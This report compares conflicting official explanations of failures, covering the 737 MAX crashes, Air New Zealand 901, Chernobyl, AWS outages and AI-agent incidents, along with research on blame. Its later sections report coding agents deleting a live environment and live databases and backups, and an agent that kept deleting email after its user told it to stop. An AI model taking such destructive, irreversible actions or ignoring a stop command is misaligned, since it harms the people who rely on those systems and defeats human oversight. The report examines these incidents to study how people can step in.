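| Case | Intervention window | What the person could see | Whom or what investigators named | What they recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK flight planning, 2023 | About 4 hours | That the system had stopped, but not why | Software that could not process a valid plan; slow escalation and recovery | Earlier help from suppliers and better documentation, among 34 changes |
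| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Under 90 seconds from the final voltage rise; about 30 minutes from the first oscillation | Oscillations, then rising voltage | Many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control | Better measurement, automatic detection of oscillations and restart tests, among 21 recommendations |
| BlueCruise, San Antonio, 2024 | Up to 12 seconds | A stopped car on a lit road; alerts about looking away | Driver's distraction and overreliance; then the car's failure to detect the Honda, and the Honda's position | Better driver monitoring, data recording and federal guidelines |
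| BlueCruise, Philadelphia, 2024 | Up to 5 seconds, or 7.9 at the speed limit | Stopped cars, possibly hidden by another vehicle | Driver's impairment and distraction; then her speed and Ford's integration of speed control | As for San Antonio, with tighter limits on speeding |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Up to 5.6 seconds | A pedestrian crossing in the dark, with no useful alert | Driver's distraction; then Uber's safety culture, the pedestrian and the state | Safety requirements for road tests |
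| FMG Nicola, 2025 | Probably minutes | A stopped engine, with a normal oil-pressure reading | False activation of a shutdown switch | The operator and port changed switch maintenance, training and emergency procedures |
| Tesla, Katy, 2026 | Not established | Not established | No cause yet; preliminary data show full accelerator input by the driver | None yet |

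## Accidents that received conflicting official explanations

Two official bodies may explain the same accident differently because one of them has new facts, asks a different question or has a different stake in the answer. All three reasons contributed to the disputes over the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand airliner and the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

### How one sensor pushed the nose down

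The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model it replaced. Boeing found that the engines tended to push the nose up when the wings were already meeting the air at a steep angle. To counteract this, it added MCAS, the automatic function that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The aircraft had a sensor on each side to measure the angle, but a high reading from one of them was enough to set off MCAS. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore keep the cycle going indefinitely. To end it, the pilots had to flip two cut-out switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's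 electric motor, and then adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS acted more than 20 times in the last six minutes before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. That crash killed 157 people.

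### The three-second assumption

When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS acted by mistake, it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The figure came from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Partly because of this assumption, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Indonesian investigators said a higher classification would have required a more rigorous analysis, which could have exposed the design problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

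The fault had also occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. Both crews took about eight seconds to respond, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 0.8 degrees in three seconds and 2.2 degrees in eight. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain first used the electric trim about 12 seconds after MCAS began to act, though he was already pulling on the control column.

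Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator. According to the NTSB, the testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. But the testers did not simulate the faulty sensor or its other effects, such as the stick shaker (the column vibration that warns of a stall) and the messages that speed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore faced one problem with fairly clear signs and did not have to decide which of several to deal with first, as the accident crews did.

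The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. This criticism of Boeing's test is convincing, because the testers left out effects that the same fault was bound to cause. But it does not show how many seconds the extra alerts delayed the crews. Measuring that would require giving similar pilots the same stabiliser movement with and without the other alerts.

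### The Indonesian account of Lion Air 610

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, criticised almost everyone involved. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), KNKT's final report gave nine contributing factors. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) notes that the flight manuals contained no information about MCAS and that the crew had not been trained on it. A message that should have warned when the angle sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft because the software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional indicator.

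KNKT also examined the crew's performance. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not do so and took about four minutes to find and start reading the checklist. Meanwhile, the captain kept control by repeatedly trimming the nose up. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining that the aircraft needed constant trimming. MCAS moved the stabiliser from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Further activations moved it lower, until a pull of 103 pounds on the column could not hold altitude.

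Reading the checklist faster might not have helped the pilots much. One step required them to compare their speed readings while the aircraft was trimmed and stable, which was impossible while MCAS kept acting. The readings also differed by only about 15 knots, and under the checklist, a speed counted as unreliable only if it differed by more than 20 knots.

The crew on the previous flight had landed safely with the same fault. An extra pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving, and the captain used the cut-out switches. This shows that a crew could step in. But the captain did not record the stick shaker or his use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew and the engineers did not learn how serious the fault had been. KNKT thought he had not understood how the symptoms were related.

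### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

A few weeks after the second crash, Ethiopia's transport minister said the pilots had followed all of Boeing's safety procedures, according to HeraldLIVE's *Investigators confirm Boeing 737 Max’s automated commands pushed nose down* (2019). In their final report of December 2022, the Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS" after a false sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. In a passage quoted by AirInsight, they argued that unprecedented events had greatly increased the crew's workload and that repeated MCAS activations made the aircraft "uncontrollable".

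France's air accident investigation bureau, BEA, had taken part in the investigation. It agreed with the Ethiopian findings on MCAS, as BEA (2023) confirmed in a press release, but it thought the investigators had left out much of what the crew did, especially before MCAS first acted. In its comments, the BEA asked them to add these contributing factors:

- The crew did not carry out the procedures for a stall warning and for unreliable airspeed.
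- The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, although the stall procedure required him to disengage it.
- The captain did not use enough electric trim to counteract MCAS.
- He did not reduce thrust when the aircraft was going too fast, and the forces on the column and the manual trim wheel became unmanageable.
- The airline had sent out information about MCAS after the Lion Air crash only through an electronic system called Logipad, which could not confirm that pilots had read and understood it.

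The US investigators also objected. Under the international rules, as Flightradar24 explains, a country leading an investigation must either incorporate other participating countries' comments or append them if asked. The Ethiopian investigators did neither with the latest comments and only linked to an older version. The NTSB therefore published its comments itself, which NTSB (2022) called an "unusual step". Leaving them out of the report made it harder for readers to judge the disagreement.

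The cockpit recording supports parts of both arguments. The times below come from the transcript in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) and are counted from when the stick shaker started.

| Time (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The stick shaker starts just after take-off |
| 0:12 and 0:17 | The captain calls for the autopilot, which does not engage |
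| 0:40 | The first officer reports the autopilot engaged |
| 1:02 | The captain calls for the flaps to come up |
| 1:12 | The autopilot disconnects, so MCAS can act once the flaps are up |
| 1:52 | The first officer suggests the cut-out switches and the captain agrees |
| 2:37 | The overspeed warning starts and continues to the end |
| 3:04 | The first officer offers to trim by hand, and soon reports that it is not working |
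| 4:29 | The crew try the autopilot again |
| 4:52 | An automatic voice warns of terrain |

The minister's statement that the crew followed all the procedures does not fit this record. The captain repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot during a stall warning. In the published transcript, the pilots mention the speed but never discuss reducing thrust. The flight data also indicate that someone switched the stabiliser motor back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS then acted one last time. In a directive issued after the Lion Air accident, the FAA had told pilots to leave the motor off.

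The first officer suggested the cut-out switches no more than 40 seconds after MCAS could first have acted. He had only 300 flying hours, and the BEA described him as overwhelmed and complained that the published transcript omitted parts that showed his difficulties. He may well have struggled, but he identified the right switches. When he suggested them, the stabiliser was at 2.3 units, compared with 4.6 before MCAS acted, and the captain was pulling on the control column with a force of 80 pounds. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the electric trim the crew needed to correct the stabiliser quickly.

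Some of the crew's omissions were also closely connected to the faulty sensor. The BEA explains that the false reading kept the automatic throttle from changing mode, which left take-off thrust set. The pilots should have noticed this, but it again required them to catch an automation failure. Because the pilots never mentioned the messages about disagreeing speed and altitude, the BEA also inferred that they had not seen them. If so, they missed the sign that should have led them to the airspeed checklist rather than knowingly ignoring the checklist, which supports the NTSB's criticism that Boeing had not considered multiple alerts.

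The BEA's evidence on trim has a similar limitation. Crews who tried the scenario in Boeing's simulator felt it was instinctive to use as much electric trim as necessary, but they were taking part in an accident investigation, so they had a good idea of what would happen.

Records of other flights help rank the causes. KNKT cites 27 cases between 2001 and 2018 in which a Boeing 737's stick shaker went off during or shortly after take-off. Eighteen crews returned, three diverted and five continued to their destination, including the Lion Air crew the evening before the crash. The outcome of one case is unknown. Crews therefore usually survived a false stall warning, but two of the three flights on which a false reading set off MCAS ended in a crash. The cases differed in other ways, and Boeing's records may be incomplete, but the contrast is good evidence that MCAS was the main cause. Aviation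 Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some participants believed the pilots' performance played an even greater role, which is hard to reconcile with this contrast.

The Ethiopian investigators therefore chose a well-supported probable cause but left out contributing factors, as the French rightly said. Lower thrust and fuller use of the electric trim would probably have improved the crew's chances. If an airline doesn't know whether its pilots have understood a safety notice, changing MCAS won't fix that. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, former NTSB member John Lauber similarly said that a report focused on Boeing misses other important lessons.

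The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed production defects, according to AirInsight. The BEA cited tests and modelling by the sensor's manufacturer, which concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the vane off. The transcript mentions an anti-ice caution six seconds after the stick shaker started, and later mentions the left vane. The caution fits a broken vane with severed heater wires, but an electrical defect could also have caused it. The manufacturer had an interest in the result, so an independent repeat of its tests would help. The cause hardly matters for the design of MCAS, because a bird strike and a manufacturing defect are both reasons not to rely on one sensor.

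New facts explain little of the dispute, since investigators from all three countries had access to the flight recorders. The countries' interests may explain more of it. The Ethiopian bureau reports to the transport ministry, and the state owns the airline. Boeing is based in the United States, but the NTSB still criticised the company in 2019. France has no such reason to protect Boeing, because it is a home of Airbus, Boeing's main competitor. The NTSB's two positions are also compatible, because in 2019 it examined whether Boeing's assumptions were sound, and in 2022 whether the Ethiopian account of the accident was complete.

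### Air New Zealand flight 901

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. The navigation computer followed a route stored before departure. At a briefing 19 days earlier, the pilots had seen a route down McMurdo Sound, over flat sea ice. Hours before take-off, airline staff changed the coordinates of the last point on the route without telling the pilots. The change moved that point about 27 nautical miles east and put the mountain in the aircraft's path.

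New Zealand's chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale, reported in 1980 that the probable cause was the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area where the surface and horizon were hard to make out, when the crew were not certain of their position. He knew about the change of coordinates but did not treat it as the main cause.

The government also set up a royal commission under a judge, Peter Mahon, who reported in 1981. He concluded that the dominant cause was the airline's mistake in changing the route without telling the crew. In his view the pilots were sure they were over the sound, and had good reason to be. In the flat light beneath the cloud, the white slope ahead looked like more sea ice. The ground-proximity warning sounded about six seconds before impact, too late for them to climb away.

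The two men disagreed mainly about what the pilots believed. Descending was reckless if the pilots were unsure of their position, but if they were confident for good reasons, a replacement crew with the same briefing and computer might well have done the same. Mahon's public hearings produced more evidence about how the airline had planned and briefed the flight, and he also asked why the crew thought they were safe. His explanation accounts for more of the evidence, but the height still matters. The aircraft was at about 1,500 feet, while the airline's written rules set a minimum of 6,000 feet. Mahon answered that earlier Antarctic flights had also flown low and that the airline knew it. This makes the descent less of a personal lapse, but the accident might not have happened if the airline had enforced its rules.

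Mahon also accused airline witnesses of "an orchestrated litany of lies". The airline challenged this accusation in court, along with his order that it pay $150,000 towards the cost of the inquiry. The Court of Appeal set aside the order in 1981, and in 1983 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, dismissed Mahon's appeal. The judges held that he had found a conspiracy without adequate evidence and without giving the people he accused a fair chance to answer. They did not overturn his explanation of the crash, which was not at issue. The rulings are therefore a reason to disregard his accusation of a cover-up, but they do not support Chippindale's view of the cause.

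### Chernobyl in 1986 and 1992

The fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. That August, Soviet experts described the accident at a meeting in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, relied on their account for its first report, INSAG-1. INSAG-1 focused mostly on the operators, who had run the reactor at very low power, withdrawn too many control rods and disabled safety systems, apparently in breach of the rules.

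The group revised its view in INSAG-7, published in 1992, after Soviet commissions had released much more information about the reactor. Some of the supposed violations had not broken any rule. For example, INSAG-1 had said that operators were prohibited from running the reactor for long periods below 700 megawatts of thermal power, but no such rule had existed. The operators had switched off the emergency core cooling system as part of the test plan, and this had not affected the outcome.

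The new information also made the design look much worse. In this type of reactor, water absorbed some of the neutrons that sustain the nuclear reaction, so when the water boiled, the power could rise and boil still more of it. The control rods were meant to stop the reaction, but they had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move in, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the reactor and briefly increased the power there. Specialists had observed this effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it could be. By the time they pressed the emergency shutdown button, they could no longer have stepped in successfully, because this was the correct action and yet the rods it inserted probably contributed to the surge that destroyed the reactor.

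INSAG-7 still described some of the operators' actions as very badly judged and human factors as a major element in the accident. The operators had continued the test at about 200 megawatts, when the plan called for at least 700, and had let the number of rods in the reactor fall below the permitted minimum. This put the reactor in a condition that no procedure covered and no independent safety body had examined. The report also recognised that the operators could not conveniently check the margin the rods provided, and that nobody had properly explained to them why this margin was so important for safety.

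The same group was answering much the same question both times, so it changed its mind mainly because of new facts. In 1986, the delegation in Vienna represented the state that had designed, built and licensed the reactor, and that state's interests affected which facts the group received.

### What each account led people to fix

The official recommendations did not always follow from the cause that investigators ranked first. On the 737 MAX, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA and directed none at the accident pilots or their airlines. The recommendations included reassessing the MAX with all possible alerts in mind, doing the same for other airliners, developing better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and providing tools that direct crews to the most urgent action. KNKT addressed recommendations to seven organisations, including Lion Air, Boeing, the FAA and the company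 that had repaired the sensor. The factors the French wanted to add would have drawn more attention to how Ethiopian Airlines trained its pilots and told them about new systems. These changes are compatible, since an airline can improve its training while Boeing redesigns MCAS.

The probable cause Chippindale gave for the flight 901 accident implied a need for stricter minimum heights and better training for flight in polar light, while Mahon's implied a need to check every change to a stored route and make sure crews know about it. A careful airline would do both, but only the route checks would protect a crew that follows the height rules and relies on the computer.

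INSAG-1 drew attention mainly to operators' training and discipline, while INSAG-7 emphasised design and the weakness of Soviet safety regulation. Yet in 1986, while the Soviet delegation's account stressed the operators' mistakes, Soviet engineers were already announcing design changes to Chernobyl-type reactors, including keeping control rods partly inserted and adding more neutron absorbers. An organisation's repairs can therefore be better evidence of what it thinks went wrong than its public explanation.

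### The limits of three cases

These accidents are famous partly because their explanations conflicted, so they aren't evidence of how often official accounts disagree. They also aren't evidence that investigators usually blame the operator first and correct themselves later. That happened with flight 901 and Chernobyl, but in the Ethiopian case the investigators blamed the software and later comments drew attention to the crew. Agencies with different interests also had different questions and expertise, so it can't be concluded from these cases that an agency's interests determined its conclusions.

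A fairer test would be to choose accidents at random and give the same evidence to several independent teams. If they usually agreed on the main cause, conflicts like these would be exceptions, but frequent disagreement would give readers good reason to be cautious about any probable cause that only one team had investigated.

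## What companies report about their own cloud and AI failures

The Ethiopian investigators left things out of their 737 MAX report, but French and American investigators had seen the same evidence and could publish what was missing. When a cloud service fails, usually the only organisation with the full records is the one that built the system, employs the engineers who repaired it and sells the product. That organisation decides whether to publish an account and how much to include, whereas Ford had no such control over the NTSB's report on BlueCruise.

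Some companies limit their own discretion over which failures to report. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents computing power and storage to other businesses, promises a public summary whenever a failure has a "broad and significant customer impact". AWS lists 18 summaries for events between April 2011 and October 2025. The promise makes it harder for AWS to keep quiet about a major outage, but AWS decides which events qualify. A small failure can reveal a serious weakness and still not qualify.

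### Blameless post-mortems

Many software companies ask their engineers to write *blameless post-mortems*. The people involved describe what they saw, believed and did, and their managers promise not to punish them for it. This is meant to produce accurate information, since often only the engineer who typed a command knows why it seemed sensible. Courtney Nash, who studies software incidents, argues in InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* that when a company names human error as the root cause, people become afraid to mention problems they think they may have caused. Like the pilots' federation, she prefers to write about "contributing factors".

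A blameless account can still describe a person's mistake. If an engineer deleted the wrong database, the account has to include that and explain why the two databases looked alike and why one command could delete either. The practice resembles the no-blame rule for air accident investigations, but it gives engineers weaker protection because the employer that promises not to blame them also decides their pay and promotion. Nash warns that if senior managers want someone to blame, their attitude will shape how the company judges incidents, whatever the engineers write. The writers may also be as reluctant to criticise their managers as to criticise each other, which would make the account too kind to the organisation.

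### The VOID study

Nash runs the VOID, a database of public reports on software incidents. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024), she searched more than 10,000 of these reports for words such as "automated", "load balancer", "self-heal" and "alert". The search found 459 candidates, and after an initial round of coding she kept 189 that involved automation.

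Her codes recorded whether automation detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it. They also marked manual intervention and follow-up actions. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the incidents, or about 142 of the 189.

That is good evidence that automated software often needs people to repair it, but the 75% is not a rescue rate, because customers had probably noticed most of these failures before engineers fixed them. The engineers ended the harm rather than preventing it. These reports also have the same selection problem as accident reports, since a company has little reason to write about a fault that its software corrected in two seconds. Including such faults would lower the 75%, though it could rise if the count also included failures that engineers caught before customers noticed.

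The choice of keywords also affects the results. A search for "alert" includes incidents in which the automation only warned someone, and a keyword search misses reports that describe an automatic process without using any of the keywords.

### What public reports leave out

Public reports rarely cover near misses, which the VOID defines as incidents that customers did not notice but that still required someone to intervene. These successful rescues are the most important cases for studying fallback operators. According to InfoQ, the VOID's researchers suggest that near misses go unreported because they are harder to detect, companies often don't start their formal incident process for them, and publicity could damage a company's reputation.

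Even published reports may give little detail about the cause of a failure. Only about a quarter of the reports in an earlier VOID analysis identified a root cause. Some of the other companies may have avoided the term "root cause" on principle, as Nash would recommend, but readers can't easily tell whether a company did so or was reluctant to disclose the cause. Many reports also don't describe the technical repair.

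Companies' accounts of incidents also tend to leave out the skill of the people who resolved them. In Google's *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, Nash recalls a conference speaker who said that his team had "stumbled upon" the solutions to a difficult kind of failure. When she asked how, his answer amounted to very capable people turning up and working it out. She objects to the heading "where we got lucky" in post-mortems for the same reason. If a company credits luck when an experienced engineer recognised the fault, it may not notice that it depends on that engineer until they leave.

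### Amazon's October 2025 outage

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's own automation made DynamoDB, a database service, unreachable in its northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB. Programs find it by name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates the name into the addresses of working machines. The machines change constantly, so AWS had automated the updates. One program, the Planner, wrote lists of addresses called plans. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong:

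1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor then replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date, and it did not check again.
4. The second Enactor deleted plans that were much older than its own. These included the old plan, which was now in use, so every address for the service in that region disappeared.
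5. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan.

Engineers call this a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when programs happen to act in a particular order. The automation could not repair the damage, so people had to. They identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

Nobody had a realistic chance to prevent the failure, and the engineers could only shorten the outage. Unless someone had been watching the slow Enactor and understood the danger, the first noticeable sign was that programs could no longer connect, and by then the outage had begun.

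The outage continued after the addresses were restored. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations with many of them, and it tried to renew so many that the attempts expired before it could finish. The engineers had no established recovery procedure for this. They tried several remedies, then limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines. Later that morning, automatic health checks were taking working equipment out of service. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Pacific time, and at 9:36 the engineers brought the equipment back by switching off this automatic response. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

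AWS attributed the outage to a hidden defect in its automation and did not blame an engineer. It switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could correct the fault, and promised extra checks against wrong plans, a limit on how much equipment the health checks could remove, and tests of the server system's recovery. The account is detailed enough for an outside engineer to follow the failure step by step, but it includes no explanation of why the first Enactor was so slow or why earlier testing missed the flaw. An independent investigator would probably have pursued both questions.

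### The Kiro interruption of December 2025

Two months later AWS had a much smaller failure involving Kiro, its AI coding agent. Such an agent can take a series of actions on a computer system, such as changing settings or deleting files, without a person specifying each one. AWS published no post-event summary, which is consistent with its rule on when to publish one if the failure was as limited as AWS says. The *Financial Times* made the failure public in February 2026, and Amazon published a rebuttal.

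According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the service ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said it affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one region. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and said the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

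The two accounts agree on more than the argument between them suggests:

| Question | Amazon | The *Financial Times*' sources |
|---|---|---|
| Did a service fail in December? | Yes, briefly, in one region | Yes, for 13 hours |
| Was Kiro involved? | Yes, but by coincidence | Yes, engineers let it make changes |
| Was the access too broad? | Yes, because of a misconfigured role | Yes, the agent had the engineer's permissions |
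| Did the agent choose to delete the environment? | No direct answer in its rebuttal | Yes |
| Did AI tools cause a second AWS outage? | No, the other event was elsewhere in Amazon | Yes |

"The person gave it too much access" and "the agent chose the action" can both be true. The agent could delete the environment only because its permissions were broad enough, and it chose to do so when a more modest repair would probably have kept the service running. If the newspaper's sources are right, the interruption required both the broad permissions and the agent's choice.

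Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. The permissions did allow that, but Amazon's argument doesn't address how likely it was in each case. An engineer with the same access might almost never delete a live environment to fix a fault. To show that the agent made no difference, Amazon would need to compare how often engineers and agents with the same permissions take such drastic steps.

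The lack of an approval step also mattered. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports Amazon's statement that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, relaying the newspaper's account, adds that two people would normally have had to approve the change, but the agent was treated as an extension of the engineer and so needed no further approval. A pause for approval would have given someone a chance to step in before the deletion. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would help whether an agent or a person issued the next drastic command.

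"User error" also doesn't specify who made the mistake. Someone other than the engineer using Kiro may have set up the role, though most readers will assume the term refers to the engineer. Without knowing who set it up, nobody can say whether the engineer is in a moral crumple zone. The engineer may have had a real choice. In Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, a senior AWS employee says that engineers let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention" and calls the outages "entirely foreseeable". Managers also had influence, since they had set a target for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week.

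Both sides have an interest in how the outage is explained. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so an outage caused by Kiro would be bad for business. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and some Amazon engineers reportedly resented having to use Kiro instead of rival tools. An independent investigator could settle the main factual question quickly by reading the log of the agent's actions.

### The same company, two standards of cause

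Amazon could have attributed its October outage to human error, as it did the December one, without contradicting the known facts. Engineers had written an Enactor that checked a plan's age only once, which is as much a human error as setting a wrong permission. Amazon could likewise have attributed the December outage to a hidden weakness, as it did the October one, because its access controls let an automated tool make a destructive change without a second approval.

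Commercial interest may explain the difference, because Amazon sells Kiro, whereas the DNS programs were internal. Other possible reasons are that nobody had done anything that looked like a mistake just before the October outage, and that the outage was so large that customers expected a full technical account. Two events are too few to tell these explanations apart.

A third dispute, in March 2026, concerned outages on Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for an internal meeting that listed new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. According to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The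 public evidence doesn't show whether the deletion corrected a mistake or protected the company's image.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". It then explained that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. By this account, the AI tool's advice was at least a contributing factor. The cause was unrelated to AI only if "cause" means the single most important one, and Amazon did not explain why the engineer's trust in the advice mattered more than the advice itself. Amazon also denied press reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

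Alexey Grigorev, an engineer writing about his own project, was more open about both parts. He was using Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, when it deleted his website's live systems and a database holding years of course material. Nolan recounts that a setup mistake on a new laptop had led the automation to treat the live systems as duplicates it could safely delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had relied on the agent too much, and that letting it carry out the changes from start to finish had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

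### How often users of AI agents had time to act

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how often people have a chance to stop an AI agent, which individual disputes can't show. They used two public databases of AI incidents, which rely mainly on press reports and held 3,754 records in June 2026. Searches for agent products, tags and words in titles found 979 records, and removing duplicates left 950. The researchers then excluded 255 that did not involve a real agent, an actual failure or a breakdown between the agent and people, leaving 695 incidents.

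The researchers defined "agent" broadly enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot as well as coding tools. In 453 incidents the system had low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each step. In the other 242 it had high autonomy, meaning it acted by itself between points where a person was involved. The researchers sorted the failures into 12 types, and one incident could belong to several. Four types relate directly to whether someone could have stepped in. The percentages below are the researchers' counts divided by the number of incidents in each autonomy group.

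| Type of failure | All 695 | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 (22%) | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 (9%) | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Someone tried to stop it or take over, and failed | 42 (6%) | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could undo or properly remedy the harm | 42 (6%) | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

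About one in twelve incidents in the whole collection therefore had a late window or none at all, compared with more than one in five of the high-autonomy incidents. The second figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent work alone, because the first includes many chatbot conversations in which the user saw every reply. Because of the same selection problem, neither figure can be used to estimate how often agents fail this way in ordinary use, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences between their counts.

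The searches also missed some incidents. When the researchers checked 280 of the records they had not selected, 23 met their criteria. If that sample was typical, they missed about 230 incidents in all. The classification seems fairly reliable, since two researchers who independently coded 139 incidents agreed closely on the level of autonomy and whether there had been time to intervene.

In one of the 54 high-autonomy cases, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. More time would have helped, because a person could have stopped it only if they were already watching, understood the command at once and had a working way to stop it. In another incident, an agent began deleting a Meta researcher's email. She noticed and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on until she reached her computer and ended the program there. By then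 it had deleted more than 200 messages. She had completed every step except stopping the agent, but her phone gave her no effective control over it, so a working stop button would have helped.

Some failures do damage before anyone notices them. An agent belonging to the website-building company Lovable wrote a login check that worked backwards, admitting the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went into use with the flaw, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users. The applications' owners could have corrected the code at any time, but they had no sign that anything was wrong. A report that gives only the time between discovery and repair would make such a failure look much shorter than it was.

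Researchers who rely on public databases also rely on disputed claims in the underlying reports. Wang and colleagues repeat the *Financial Times*' version of the Kiro interruption as fact, so their evidence includes an action that Amazon has not publicly confirmed. They note that neither database records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval or whether anyone could reverse the result. The company that runs an agent could usually get most of these details from its own logs and could publish them without naming any employee.

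## How the named cause affects blame and repairs

The cause named in a report can affect both who gets blamed and what gets repaired. When Amazon attributed the Kiro interruption to "user error", most readers probably pictured a careless engineer and expected a remedy aimed at engineers. Researchers have studied blame by asking ordinary people to assign fault in invented accidents, and they have studied repairs by comparing what people recommend after reading or writing a report.

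### Blaming the person who takes over

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery had 30 people eligible to serve on American juries read 16 short reports of accidents involving a partly automated car. In every report, the AI prompted the driver to take over before the accident. The reports differed in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how long after the takeover the accident happened. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault.

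The average answer was 12.5, about 2.5 standard deviations from the midpoint. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. All 16 reports had averages below 28. In case people found it odd to blame software, Avery gave the same reports to two more groups of thirty and replaced "the AI" on the scale with its developers or the company that created it. The averages were 12.5 for the developers and 15.4 for the company.

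Avery calls this pattern "fumble bias", but lopsided scores show bias only if the driver deserved less of the fault. In some of the reports the driver had been in control for 30 minutes or more before the accident, so it seems right to hold that driver mainly responsible. Even the quicker accidents came "moments or minutes" after the takeover, and drivers in simulators need less than three seconds on average to take over. Avery had also told participants that the AI was proven in testing and on real roads, which may have encouraged them to blame something other than the AI. Still, no combination of late warning, bad weather and lack of practice in the experiment came close to moving most of the fault to the machine.

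Another 35 people each read one report and answered questions about fault, blame, legal liability and several kinds of cause. Their answers hardly differed from one term to the next. This gives some support to the complaint by the pilots' federation, IFALPA, that readers confuse a cause with liability, although Avery did not test the wording of real accident reports.

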